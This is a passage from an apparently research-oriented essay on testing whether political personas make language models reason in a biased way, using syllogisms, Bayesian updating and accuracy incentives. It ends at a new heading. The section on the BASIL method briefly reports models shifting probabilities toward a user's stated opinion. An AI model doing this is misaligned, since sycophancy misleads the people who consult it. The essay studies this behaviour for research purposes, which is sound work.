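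| **Invalid, uncongenial:** All gun bans are torps. All things that reduce crime are torps. Therefore, all gun bans reduce crime. | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The invalid arguments have the same form as "All dogs are animals, all cats are animals, therefore all dogs are cats." The first and last problems are congruent because the correct answer matches the one the persona would like to give. The congruence gap is 0 for the sound reasoner, 100 points for the opinion reproducer and 24 points for the partly biased persona. The opinion reproducer gives the same answer to the first two arguments, which have identical conclusions. A persona that answers them differently must be using the arguments' form at least some of the time.

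Syllogisms have another advantage over the gun-control tables. A Republican can call an argument for gun control valid and still reject one of its premises, so the persona never has to break character to answer correctly. This makes its errors harder to explain as faithful role-play. However, the model could still be portraying someone who confuses "valid" with "true", as many real people do.

### How people judge political syllogisms

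In their first experiment, Gampa and colleagues gave 16 political syllogisms to 924 visitors to a psychology website and told them to assume that the premises were true. Half of the arguments were valid. Half had conclusions that suited liberals, and the other half had conclusions that suited conservatives. People judged 73% of the arguments correctly. The more conservative they were, the more readily they accepted conservative arguments and the less readily they accepted liberal ones. This tendency was about as strong for valid arguments as for invalid ones, which suggests that politics changed people's threshold for saying "valid" (c) rather than their ability to tell valid from invalid (d′).

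The second experiment used more conversational arguments. In one, Judge Wilson holds that people may end the life of any living thing that is not a person. She also considers a fetus to be a person, and concludes that nobody may end a fetus's life. The argument is invalid because her rule covers only living things that are not persons. The 1,489 participants had just practised with feedback on four simple arguments, but they got only 53% of the political ones right, barely better than guessing.

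In a third experiment, with a nationally representative sample of 1,109 liberals and conservatives, the bias was weaker and appeared only for conservative conclusions. The two groups did equally well on arguments without political content. Calvillo, Swan and Rutchick (2019), in *Ideologically Motivated Reasoning with Political Arguments*, found the same general bias among 414 people.

Keller, Hazelaar and colleagues (2023), in *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning*, used made-up words like "torp" in their syllogisms. The table shows how often the people at the two political extremes were right in their third experiment:

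| Argument | Very liberal | Very conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, liberal conclusion | 87% | 74% |
| Invalid, liberal conclusion | 40% | 59% |
| Valid, conservative conclusion | 74% | 91% |
| Invalid, conservative conclusion | 52% | 40% |

The congruence gap is 12.5 points for the very liberal group and 18 for the very conservative one, or about 15 on average. The groups had only 43 and 39 people, so the estimate is rough, but it is similar to the advantage people have on congenial tables. The bias appeared whether or not people were paid for correct answers.

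Ordinary beliefs had a larger effect than politics in the same experiment. Some of the politically neutral syllogisms had obviously true conclusions, such as that all steel hammers are hard, and others had obviously false ones. People correctly judged 92% of valid arguments with true conclusions and 67% of invalid ones with false conclusions, but only 74% of valid arguments with false conclusions and 40% of invalid ones with true conclusions. On average, accuracy was 22.5 points higher when the conclusion's truth matched the argument's validity.

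According to *When Political Ideology Undermines Logical Reasoning*, a summary published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, people's agreement with the conclusions entirely explained the political bias of both liberals and conservatives. The bias may therefore arise without any special motive, which fits the old objection that prior beliefs can explain findings of motivated reasoning.

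### Belief bias in models

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models without political personas, although their prompt called the model an expert in syllogistic reasoning. They wrote 40 syllogisms and made three variants of each by replacing the meaningful words with nonsense, reversing the premises, or both. They measured belief bias as accuracy when validity and believability agreed minus accuracy when they conflicted. The bias averaged 10.8 points and was largest in Llama 3.2 3B, at 46.9 points. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B, had a bias of less than 2 points, and two models had a negative bias.

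These figures probably overstate the average bias, because the researchers labelled all the nonsense conclusions "unbelievable". As a result, 64 of the 82 arguments where validity and believability agreed were invalid, compared with only 20 of the 78 where they conflicted. A model that answered "incorrect" every time would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second. It would appear to have a belief bias of 52 points, even though its answers didn't depend on believability.

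Llama 3.2 3B behaved similarly, accepting only 16% of the valid arguments and about 2% of the invalid ones. At those rates, it would have shown a gap of about 43 points even with no belief bias, so belief accounts for perhaps 4 of its 46.9 points. Gemma 3 27B, by contrast, accepted most arguments, which gave it a score of −13.7, but the same calculation suggests a real bias of about +11. Across all 14 models, this correction lowers the average from 10.8 to roughly 4 points. The bias on meaningful arguments alone could be larger, since half of the 160 items were nonsense.

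A better measure takes the difference in accuracy between believable and unbelievable conclusions, separately for valid and invalid arguments, then averages the two differences. SemEval used this as one half of its "content effect". The other half was the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, which also reflects any habit of answering "valid" regardless of content. An experiment on personas should report the two halves separately, because a persona could change either one. If the experiment has equal numbers of all four kinds of argument, such a habit already cancels out in the ordinary congruence gap.

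### Why near-perfect scores hide a bias

The best model in Poddar and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 99.6% of the time. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 5,000 valid Japanese syllogisms whose conclusions contradicted common beliefs, and GPT-5-mini got 99.7% right. Since every argument was valid, a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, so this test can't distinguish accurate judgment from a tendency to answer "yes". Newer models are presumably at least as accurate on arguments this simple.

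A test has a ceiling effect when scores are so close to perfect that real differences no longer show. If a persona raised a model's error rate on incongruent syllogisms from 1% to 2%, it would add less than one mistake, on average, across 80 such arguments. An experiment would need about 2,300 arguments in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

When accuracy is near 100%, a small gap doesn't show that the bias is small. The partly biased reasoner in the first table has a d′ of 2, and its politics shift its threshold by half a standard deviation in each direction, which produces a gap of 24 points. With a d′ of 5, the same shift would produce accuracies of about 99.9% and 97.7%, a gap of about 2 points. The stronger reasoner is just as biased, but it distinguishes valid from invalid arguments so well that the bias rarely changes its answer.

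Giving small effects more weight in the score doesn't solve this. As *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) explains, the competition combined accuracy and content effect (CE) like this:

**Combined score = accuracy / [1 + ln(1 + CE)]**

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that reached 96.3% accuracy with a content effect of 2.15, for a score of 96.3 / (1 + 1.15), or about 45. The gap between 45 and a perfect 100 comes from a few wrong answers. The formula ranks competitors, but it makes differences look larger without making them more certain.

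Harder arguments are more useful. SemEval added irrelevant premises in some of its tasks and translated arguments into other languages. Researchers could also chain several syllogisms together or use conversational wording like that of the Judge Wilson argument. The difficulty should come from the logic, because vague wording would make the answer key disputable. A baseline accuracy of 70 to 90% is a reasonable aim, since it leaves room for both gains and losses. Researchers who select arguments because the baseline model got them wrong should measure the baseline again in new runs. Some of the original errors will have been bad luck, so without new runs the persona will seem to help even if it has no effect.

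Limiting how much a model reasons before answering also lowers its score. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, GPT-5-nano fell from 98.8% at medium reasoning effort to 69.2% at the minimum. The lower score is far enough from 100% for a persona to raise or lower it noticeably, but an effect found this way may disappear when the model is allowed to reason more.

Easy syllogisms can still show that a persona makes a model reason worse. If a model gets 99% right without a persona and 75% with one, it clearly had the ability to do better. An unchanged 99% is much less informative, because the persona could still cause a bias that would show on harder problems.

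### Personality prompts and human-like answers

In *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning*, Nighojkar, Moydinboyev and colleagues (2025) gave models personas based on five standard personality traits. One persona was "flexible, spontaneous, extravagant, and careless". The experiment did not measure whether such personas make models reason worse, though the title might suggest that they do, since people make many mistakes.

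The study used 45 problems, of which only eight were syllogisms. The others included stereotypes, common fallacies and stories about crime suspects. For each problem, 30 people chose one of six answers, from "absolutely must be false" to "absolutely must be true", first in a hurry and then with time to think. The researchers compared the spread of these answers with the spread of ten answers from a model, which they got either by repeating a plain prompt ten times or by using ten different personalities. With six options, the personalities' answers matched the human spread at least as well as the plain prompt's answers did.

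The score measures how closely a model's answers match people's answers, including their mistakes. If 18 of 30 people accept an invalid argument, a model scores best by accepting it 60% of the time, and a model that correctly rejects it every time scores worse. The researchers also used "accuracy" to mean agreement with the most common human answer.

The personalities may not explain the closer match to people's answers. Ten different prompts tend to produce more varied answers than one prompt repeated ten times, and people's answers vary a lot. The personality prompt also included an instruction to pick the first answer the model thought of, which the plain prompt lacked. Rescoring the eight syllogisms for validity would be a start, but eight problems are far too few to show whether a personality makes a model less logical.

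### The missing test of political personas

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have had a model with a political persona judge whether syllogisms are valid. The closest is *Assessing Reliability and Political Bias In LLMs' Judgements* (Gubelmann and Karray, 2025), which uses pairs of logically equivalent inferences in English and German, one with a conclusion favouring the left and the other the right. Some are valid because of their form, and others because of what their words mean, as when "Ann is older than Ben" implies that Ben is younger than Ann. The 16 model configurations tested were generally unreliable. This design measures a political lean in the models themselves, which a persona experiment would have to separate from the effect of the persona.

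Most of the materials for the missing experiment already exist. Keller and colleagues' syllogisms cover six political issues, and researchers can easily replace the made-up words and write harder versions. A model could judge the syllogisms as a liberal, as a conservative and with no persona. Neutral syllogisms with true and false conclusions would show whether the persona increases belief bias in general. The labels "follows" and "does not follow" would be safer than Keller and colleagues' "correct" and "incorrect", which a persona could take to mean true and false. It is also important to ask each persona separately whether it agrees with the conclusions, because agreement explained the bias in people.

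The human results can also help show whether a persona is imitating real partisans. Real partisans have a congruence gap of about 15 points, but they also accept roughly half of invalid political arguments and do badly on neutral ones. A persona that copied them faithfully would make all of these errors. If it judged neutral arguments almost perfectly and erred only on incongruent political ones, its errors would be more selectively partisan than those of the people it was supposed to portray.

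## Weighing new evidence against Bayes' rule

An argument is either valid or invalid, but most evidence about gun laws or tax cuts only makes a claim more or less likely. Bayes' rule specifies exactly how much evidence should change a probability. Two personas that start with opposite beliefs can both follow the rule correctly and still disagree. To use it, a researcher has to know what each persona believed beforehand and how strong the evidence is, and the strength of the evidence is usually harder to establish.

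### How far a belief should move

In its odds form, the rule is:

**Posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false.

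Suppose that a gun ban either lowers crime or raises it. A liberal persona assigns a probability of 0.8 to the ban lowering crime, and a conservative persona assigns 0.2. Both then read a study whose result is three times as likely if the ban lowers crime as if it raises crime. The liberal's odds that the ban lowers crime go from 4 to 12, a probability of about 0.92. The conservative's go from 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of about 0.43. Both updates follow Bayes' rule, so the conservative makes no reasoning error by still thinking that the ban probably raises crime.

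The conservative moved by 23 percentage points and the liberal by only 12, although both gave the study the same weight. Changes in log odds are a better comparison, because the log odds rose by 1.1 (the natural log of 3) for both.

Now take a distorted reasoner, who uses a ratio of 3 for congenial evidence but only 1.5 for uncongenial evidence. The table shows the probability each persona gives to "the ban lowers crime":

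| Persona and study | Before | After, by Bayes' rule | After, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal, study finds less crime | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Liberal, study finds more crime | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Conservative, study finds less crime | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Conservative, study finds more crime | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

After reading one study of each kind, a Bayesian returns to their starting belief. The distorted liberal ends at 0.89 and the distorted conservative at 0.11, so they end up further apart even though the evidence was balanced.

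We can call these reasoners distorted only because the example fixes the true likelihood ratio at 3. Otherwise, a conservative who moves from 0.20 to 0.27 might have good reasons for assigning the study a ratio of only 1.5. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) points out that we can't tell whether someone updated correctly just from their beliefs before and after.

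### Doubting a study because of its result

*At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) describes Lord, Ross and Lepper's capital punishment experiment, in which both sides rated research more highly when it agreed with them. A perfect Bayesian would do this too, so it isn't necessarily a sign of bias.

Suppose half of all studies of gun bans are sound and reach the right conclusion 90% of the time, while the other half are so flawed that their conclusions are coin tosses. A reader who is 80% sure that a ban lowers crime should expect 74% of sound studies to find less crime (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), compared with 50% of flawed ones. A study that finds less crime therefore has a 60% chance of being sound, or 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50), while a study that finds more crime has a 34% chance, or 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50). The reader is right to put more trust in the study that finds less crime, even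 if both describe identical methods, just as an adult is right to distrust a bathroom scale that reads 20 kilograms.

The lower rating doesn't justify a smaller update, though. Across sound and flawed studies together, a study has a 70% chance of reporting a given result if that result is true and a 30% chance if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 2.3 in both directions. A reader who lowers the unwelcome study's probability of being sound to 34%, then uses that figure to decide how much to update, counts the prior belief twice. The ratio becomes about 1.75 for the unwelcome study and 2.8 for the welcome one. This is close to the distorted reasoner in the table, but a plausible error in applying Bayes' rule can produce it without any motive.

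A persona's rating of a study's quality is therefore poor evidence of motivated reasoning. The probabilities the persona gives before and after reading the study are more useful, although double counting could still explain why they shift more for studies on one side.

### What changes when the result changes

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, apply a similar objection to two common designs. In Outcome Switching, researchers describe the same methods to everyone but vary whether the result is politically congenial. In Party Cues, they give everyone the same information but vary whether the source endorsing it is politically congenial. A randomised experiment isolates the effect of political motivation only if the random assignment changes nothing else that affects people's reasoning. Tappin and colleagues argue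 that both designs often break this condition. For example, switching the result also changes how well it fits what people already believe.

The objection affects a lot of research. *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (Ditto et al., 2019) reviewed 51 studies in which liberals and conservatives judged information that was nearly identical except in whether it suited their politics. Both sides showed a robust bias, but prior beliefs could explain at least some of it.

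Party cues are also a problem because they are informative. In Little and Nunnari's first experiment, learning that members of their own party supported a ballot proposition affected people's voting intentions more than twice as much as reading a reason in its favour. People who believe that their party tends to back good policies should respond to its members' support.

A researcher can adapt Outcome Switching to a persona by stating the strength of the evidence instead of leaving the persona to judge it. For example, the prompt could say that crime fell in 80 of 100 towns with a gun ban and rose in the other 20. An auditor examines one of these towns, chosen at random, and reports the true direction of change 75% of the time, whether crime fell or rose. The likelihood ratio is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. If the auditor reports a rise, the correct probability that crime fell in that town is 0.57 for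 every persona, because the prompt also supplies the prior. The researcher then swaps "fell" and "rose" throughout, as with the reversed gun-control tables, and compares the errors in log odds.

Researchers can fix Party Cues in the same way, by stating the same accuracy record for a Democratic auditor and a Republican auditor. If a persona still learns less from the other party's auditor, that auditor's reliability no longer justifies the difference, unless the persona disputes the stated record. The researcher should ask the persona to repeat the record before it answers.

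Little and Nunnari note that people given such problems usually update their beliefs in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Models may do the same without any persona, so a small update is a sign of bias only if it is smaller for unwelcome evidence than for equally strong welcome evidence.

### Thaler's uninformative messages

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) tested people on real political questions without telling them what to believe beforehand. One question gave the American murder rate in 2008, before Barack Obama took office, and asked what it was in 2016. People gave a guess that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then read a message saying that the answer was greater than their guess, or that it was less. The message came from either True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong. People estimated the chance that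 it came from True News.

If the guess really is the middle of a person's beliefs, the answer is above it with probability ½. True News says "greater" when the answer is above the guess and Fake News says "greater" when it is below, so each is equally likely to send that message. The same holds for "less". The message therefore says nothing about its source, and a Bayesian should trust both messages equally. Thaler models everyone else by adding a term for motive:

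**Log odds of True News = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio + φ × (motive)**

Since the likelihood ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0. The motive term is positive when the message is attractive and negative when it is unattractive, and φ is the person's susceptibility to the motive. A general reluctance to update, or a tendency to neglect the prior, would affect both messages equally. The person finds one message more believable than the other only if φ is above zero.

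The main analysis covered 897 American online workers who preferred one of the two parties. On nine political topics, they thought messages that suited their party were 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages that did not (standard error 0.6). Their trust in messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, lay in between. The difference was larger among stronger partisans, and a preregistered replication a year later confirmed it. If trust centred on 50%, a 9-point gap means people treated a message that suited their party as if it carried evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2.

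With a persona, the researcher can send both messages to the same character in separate conversations, which is impossible with a person. Three other differences need more care:

- **The model may know the answer.** Suppose a Republican persona guesses 70 murders per million and the model has learned that the figure was lower. It then has good reason to trust the message "less", which happens to be the uncongenial one, and this would hide a bias. Questions about an invented town, or about figures published after the model's training, avoid the problem.
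- **The guess may not be a median.** The researcher can ask for the probability that the answer is above the guess. If the persona says 60%, and the two sources are equally likely, it should trust "greater" at 60% and "less" at 40%.
- **The persona may simply endorse what its side says.** This is opinion reproduction, and it would produce the same gap as a motive. Telling the persona that True News sends 90% of the messages helps to separate them. A biased reasoner should trust both messages much more than before, while a persona that only repeats its side's claims will answer as it did before.

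Little and Nunnari use another test, which works with ordinary political arguments. A Bayesian's final belief shouldn't depend on the order in which information arrives, so they varied when people learned something that might give them a motive to favor one side. In the first experiment, seeing a party endorsement before rather than after the other information made no difference. In the second, they randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. People assigned to argue for it were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it when they learned their side after the information, and nearly 12% more likely when they learned it before.

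An assigned side is the closest human equivalent of a persona, so experiments that assign people a side are probably a better guide than experiments on party labels. A researcher could put "You are a lifelong Republican" before the evidence in one prompt and after it in another. Because the position of any text can affect a model, the researcher should also make this change with a persona that has only a name.

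### Getting the likelihoods from the model

Real evidence doesn't come with a stated likelihood ratio, so *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) gets the probabilities from the model. For a claim X and evidence E, it prompts the model separately for the probability of X, the probability of E if X is true, the probability of E if X is false, and the probability of X given E. It then uses the first three answers to calculate what the fourth should be. If the first three answers are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, Bayes' rule gives (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), or about 0.92. A fourth answer of 0.85 is then about 0.07 too low given the other three.

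They designed this to study sycophancy on questions that have no answer key, such as whether an action is moral. The models were small, had no persona, and were not very consistent. With no outside opinion in the prompt, their typical error (root mean square) ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, on a scale from 0 to 1.

This method would miss a persona that distorts how the model weighs evidence. A conservative persona with a prior of 0.2 might say that an unwelcome study has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, apply Bayes' rule correctly and answer 0.27. Its measured error would be zero, because the bias is already in the likelihoods. The researcher should therefore also calculate the posterior from the persona's prior and the no-persona baseline's likelihoods. If the baseline puts the ratio at 3, the persona should have reached 0.43. Some of that difference could still reflect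 the character's beliefs about who publishes such studies, so it is safer to state the ratio in the problem where the task allows it.

Another part of the method is easier to apply to personas. Anyone's opinion may count as evidence, so Atwell and colleagues compared an opinion attributed to the user with the same opinion attributed to a third person. When they asked GPT-4o-mini for probabilities directly, a third person's opinion moved the model's log odds by 0.32, and attributing it to the user added only 0.08. The equivalent control in a persona experiment is a prompt that describes what most Republicans think without telling the model to be one. Any further change under the persona then comes from the role rather than the information.

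They also found that a user's opinion sometimes reduced the error, because the model had updated too little and the opinion pushed it in the right direction. A persona could accidentally improve a model's score in the same way, so the researcher should report the direction of the errors as well as their size.

New evidence can have a correct direction of update even when a problem gives no probabilities. *DERELAB* (2026) uses reasoning problems in which each new fact strengthens a conclusion, weakens it or has no effect. It treats a fact as incongruent when the fact weakens a conclusion that the model has just accepted. The tested belief is the model's own previous answer, but a researcher could test a persona's belief instead. Knowing only the correct direction would let the researcher detect a persona that doesn't update or updates the wrong way, but not one that updates half as much as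 it should.

### Following a rule in simulated trials

If a model can imitate a biased way of updating on request, a persona that appears biased may also be imitating one. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with criminal trials from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A model played the court and received the evidence in three rounds, either starting with the evidence favouring conviction or in the reverse order. The prompt specified a rule for updating the model's belief in the defendant's guilt.

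One of the rules was Grether's, which raises each part of Bayes' rule to a power:

**Posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β**

With α and β both equal to 1, this is Bayes' rule. A reasoner with a β below 1 learns too little from evidence. A β of 0.37 turns a likelihood ratio of 3 into 1.5. The distorted reasoner from the beginning therefore has a β of 1 for congenial evidence and 0.37 for uncongenial evidence. Grether's rule with a single β could not describe a partisan, because it would give both kinds of evidence the same weight.

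Cheng and colleagues also tested a rule they call motivated updating, in which the court is motivated to stay close to its prior belief rather than to favour either side. When the evidence for conviction came first, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases after the first round under Bayes' rule and in 77% under the motivated rule. Llama-3.3-70B's rate rose from 85% to 96%. The two models were not tested on exactly the same cases, but at least one of them probably applied the rule incorrectly. Cheng and colleagues conclude that large models can follow such rules and that small ones often cannot.

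They also report that all the models convicted more often when the evidence for conviction came first, even when told to follow Bayes' rule, and compare this to motivated reasoning in people. Only the final round can show such an error, because until then the two courts have seen different evidence. Even an error in that round would be an order effect rather than motivated reasoning, because the model has no side to defend. An order effect under a persona means little until the researcher subtracts the baseline model's order effect.

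In this study, the researchers can calculate a Bayesian posterior as the normative answer for trials whose pieces of evidence are roughly independent. The posterior's accuracy depends on ratings of evidence strength from Gemini 2.5 Pro, though human raters largely agreed with them. Training reduced small models' average belief error by 26.5%, but that error was measured against whichever rule the prompt specified, including the biased ones, so a model could score perfectly by following a biased rule exactly, even though its answers were wrong.

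The researchers also compared equations with personas as ways of imitating real judges. They fitted Grether's rule to the verdicts from 446 court sessions and put the resulting values into the prompt. With the stronger models, this prompt matched the real verdicts 4.7 to 9.1% better than a persona did. The comparison measures how closely a model resembles the judges, not whether it reasons correctly, because the judges' verdicts may have been wrong.

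### Matching how people change their minds

Two other studies from 2026 compare personas with people who changed their minds, but neither uses a task with a correct answer. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), 391 British participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed with statements about a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. They then read three Reddit comments on each topic and rated the statements again. Six models received each participant's profile, original rating and the comments they had read, and predicted the new rating.

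Five of the six models showed no significant tendency to predict too high or too low. Their individual predictions were much less accurate, with average errors between 0.64 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.90 for Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-5-Mini's average error was only 0.01 points when errors in opposite directions were allowed to cancel, but 0.82 when direction was ignored. The models changed their ratings more often than people did, but usually by less. Their rankings of how convincing the comments were had almost no relation to the participants' rankings.

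The models needed the participants' original ratings to predict their final ones. When the models had to guess the original ratings from demographics and personality, they guessed too few extreme opinions and also failed to predict the final ratings. When they were given the original ratings, removing the demographic and personality details made no consistent difference. A researcher who wants to study how a persona updates its beliefs should therefore state its prior belief in the prompt, because describing the character is a poor way to produce one.

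*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) uses human data from America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 registered voters read balanced policy briefings and discussed them. Wali and Tayyab built a persona from each voter's demographics, including party, and asked five models to answer survey questions with and without the briefing. The most striking results concern ratings, from 0 to 10, of five statements about people on the other side of politics, such as "They are not thinking clearly".

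They report that people's average rating fell by 0.21 points, meaning less hostility. GPT-5.1's rose by 0.50, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B fell by 1.04 to 1.42, which they describe as five to seven times the human change. DeepSeek V3 hardly moved. However, one of the five statements is charitable ("They have good reasons"), and people's agreement with it rose by a full point. The reported average counts that as an increase in hostility. Reversing that item gives a different picture:

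| | Reported average change | Average with the charitable item reversed |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.21 | −0.62 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | +0.53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | −1.31 |

GPT-5.1 still moves in the wrong direction, but Gemini's change is about twice the human one rather than more than six times.

Wali and Tayyab also replaced the briefing with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as pasta, gardening and chess. Both models they tested became less hostile by 0.75 points. These articles are not evidence about political opponents, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and the correct change is zero. This is the only part of the study with a normative answer, and both models got it wrong. If the figures cover the same statements, more than half of Gemini's apparent response to the briefing would have occurred with irrelevant text. For GPT-5.1, the political content accounts for a shift of about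 1.25 points towards hostility, from −0.75 with the Wikipedia articles to +0.50 with the briefing.

Wali and Tayyab attribute these shifts to the models following their own stereotypes of partisans instead of reasoning from the briefing. That may be right, but party loyalty doesn't explain GPT-5.1's results well, because its largest rise in hostility (0.69) was among independents, who have no party to defend. The researchers also turned off GPT-5.1's reasoning and made every model answer with only a number, so the models had little opportunity to weigh the briefing. The human voters also took part in moderated discussions with one another, which the models' briefing left out.

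The order of the prompt also mattered. The standard version put the persona after the briefing. Moving the persona to the front eliminated the cases in which Gemini's changes went in the opposite direction from people's, but its changes were still far too large.

### Whose probability is it?

When a model playing a Republican gives a probability of 20%, the figure may be its prediction of what a Republican would say, including any mistakes. Atwell and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by treating stated probabilities as "behavioral commitments" and making no claim about the model's internal state. Inconsistent commitments are a fault in a system that people consult for advice, whatever their cause.

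The figures also depend on how the researcher asks for them. When Atwell and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini how many times out of ten it would call a claim true, instead of asking for a probability, its typical error rose from 0.20 to 0.42. An apparent bias of 0.1 or 0.2 in one format could therefore disappear in another. At a minimum, a persona's probabilities for "lowers crime" and "raises crime" should add up to 1 when the researcher asks for them separately. A persona that gives "lowers crime" a probability of 0.2 should also turn down an even bet on it.

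Agreement between such answers would show that 20% reliably describes the character, but not that it is the model's own estimate. Measuring the model's internal activations may help determine whether it is. A simpler test is to give the persona's figures to the same model without a persona, and ask what someone with a prior of 0.2 should believe after seeing evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. If it answers 0.43 and the persona answers 0.27, the model can do the calculation, and the persona has changed either how the model used the evidence or what it was willing to say.

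## Asking the persona to be accurate

When a model gets a problem wrong under a persona but can solve it otherwise, it may have misused the evidence, or it may just have given the answer the persona's side would like. Survey researchers have the same trouble interpreting people's answers. A Democrat who says that unemployment rose under a Republican president may believe it or may only be expressing support for their party. One way to find out is to give people a reason to be accurate, such as a small payment for a correct answer. The payment can persuade people to give a right answer they were holding back, but it can't correct an answer that came from misreading the evidence.

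This reasoning isn't conclusive, because a reward may also make people think harder and correct a real mistake. But some errors seem to persist despite a reward. In Keller and colleagues' experiments with political syllogisms, the bias appeared even when people earned money for correct answers.

### Paying partisans for correct answers

*You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) reports two experiments with national samples of Americans while George W. Bush was president, one with 618 people in 2004 and one with 1,511 in 2008. Each person answered five factual questions about topics such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of people without health insurance. In 2004, a random subset could earn $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, a third could earn $2, and another third saw a message that explained that the questions had right and wrong answers and asked people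 to answer "as accurately as you can".

Prior and colleagues called an error congenial if it suited the person's party. For a Republican, that usually meant making the economy look better than it was. They measured bias as the share of congenial errors minus the share of uncongenial ones, leaving out people who leaned towards neither party. These are the 2008 results for questions that did not mention Bush:

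| | No incentive | Accuracy message | $2 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial errors | 38.3% | 34.9% | 34.1% |
| Correct answers | 33.2% | 33.5% | 35.7% |
| Uncongenial errors | 28.4% | 31.6% | 30.3% |
| Bias | 10 points | 3 points | 4 points |

The message cost nothing and reduced the bias about as much as payment did, which cut it from 11.5 points to 6.1 across both experiments. But the estimates are rough. The message's effect was 6.6 points with a standard error of 3.5, and Prior and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach significance.

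Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) found much the same in two experiments, reported in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*. Prior and colleagues put the reduction in that study at slightly more than half of the gap between the parties. The reduction was larger in the second experiment, when people could also earn money for admitting that they didn't know.

### What the smaller gap shows

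Bullock and colleagues concluded that the gap between the parties' factual beliefs "may be more illusory than real". Prior and colleagues distinguish motivated responding, in which people know an unwelcome answer, or could work it out, but don't give it, from motivated processing, in which they dismiss or play down the unwelcome information. They think much of what looks like motivated processing in ordinary surveys is motivated responding.

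However, motivated responding covers two kinds of people. Some know that unemployment fell but say that it rose. Others don't know, and guess that it rose because a party they oppose holds the White House. Paying people may get the truth from the first group and a less partisan guess from the second, who weren't hiding anything. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a 2019 review article, similarly separates beliefs that people already hold from answers they construct on the spot and from cheerleading. Paying for "don't know" answers reduced the gap further, which suggests that guessing accounts for a fair part of it.

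If people had known the right answers and withheld them, the accuracy message should have made correct answers more common, but it barely did. Congenial errors fell by 3.4 points and uncongenial errors rose by 3.2, so the message seems to have made people less partisan without making them more accurate. Prior and colleagues call this overcorrection. Money worked better, raising correct answers by 4.2 points across the two experiments.

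A persona could overcorrect in the same way. Suppose it reads 90% of congruent tables and 60% of incongruent ones correctly, and after an accuracy instruction it reads 75% of each correctly. The congruence gap falls from 30 points to zero, but the persona makes as many mistakes as before, so a researcher who reports only the gap would wrongly conclude that the instruction had worked.

Prior and colleagues also found that the incentives reduced bias mainly among people who knew a lot about politics, who were the most biased group without incentives. This makes sense if people must know the right answer before they can withhold it. The incentives also seemed to work only about half as well when the questions mentioned President Bush, though that difference could easily be chance. A persona instruction is a much stronger reminder of party than one mention of a president, so an error that persists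 after a mild request for accuracy isn't necessarily hard to correct.

A payment can change how carefully people read the evidence only if they learn about it beforehand. If they learn about it after the evidence has gone, it can change only how they remember, guess and report. Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2023), in *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, tested payments with data about mask mandates. They announced the payment before showing the table to see whether it would reduce biased reading, whereas an earlier study had announced it afterwards to measure biased reporting. A model's prompt normally keeps the table in view, so the model can reread it even when the instruction comes after the table. To copy the later timing, a researcher would have to remove the table from the conversation before giving the instruction.

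### Why the test is ambiguous for a model

A model has no use for a dollar. A promise of payment is just more text in the prompt, and at most it suggests that the user wants correct answers. The researcher might as well ask for accuracy directly, but a model playing a lifelong Republican could take "be accurate" in at least three ways:

- **Get the facts right while staying in the role.** This is what the researcher wants.
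- **Portray the character accurately.** The model should then make whatever mistakes a lifelong Republican would make, so the errors will remain even if they are only a performance.
- **Drop the role.** Accuracy should then return to the baseline whatever caused the errors, including a real distortion.

An improvement is therefore weak evidence that the persona was only performing, and its absence is weak evidence against this. Borah and colleagues' accuracy nudge has this problem because it also told the agents not to let their party influence them. Gupta and colleagues' debiasing instructions mostly stayed within the role but were unreliable.

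One way to keep the role intact is to offer the incentive to the character. The prompt could describe a lifelong Republican taking a quiz that pays $2 for each correct answer, since wanting the money is consistent with being a Republican. But a model that has learned about the published payment experiments might halve its bias only because real partisans did in those experiments.

### Accuracy and loyalty cues in Pate's experiments

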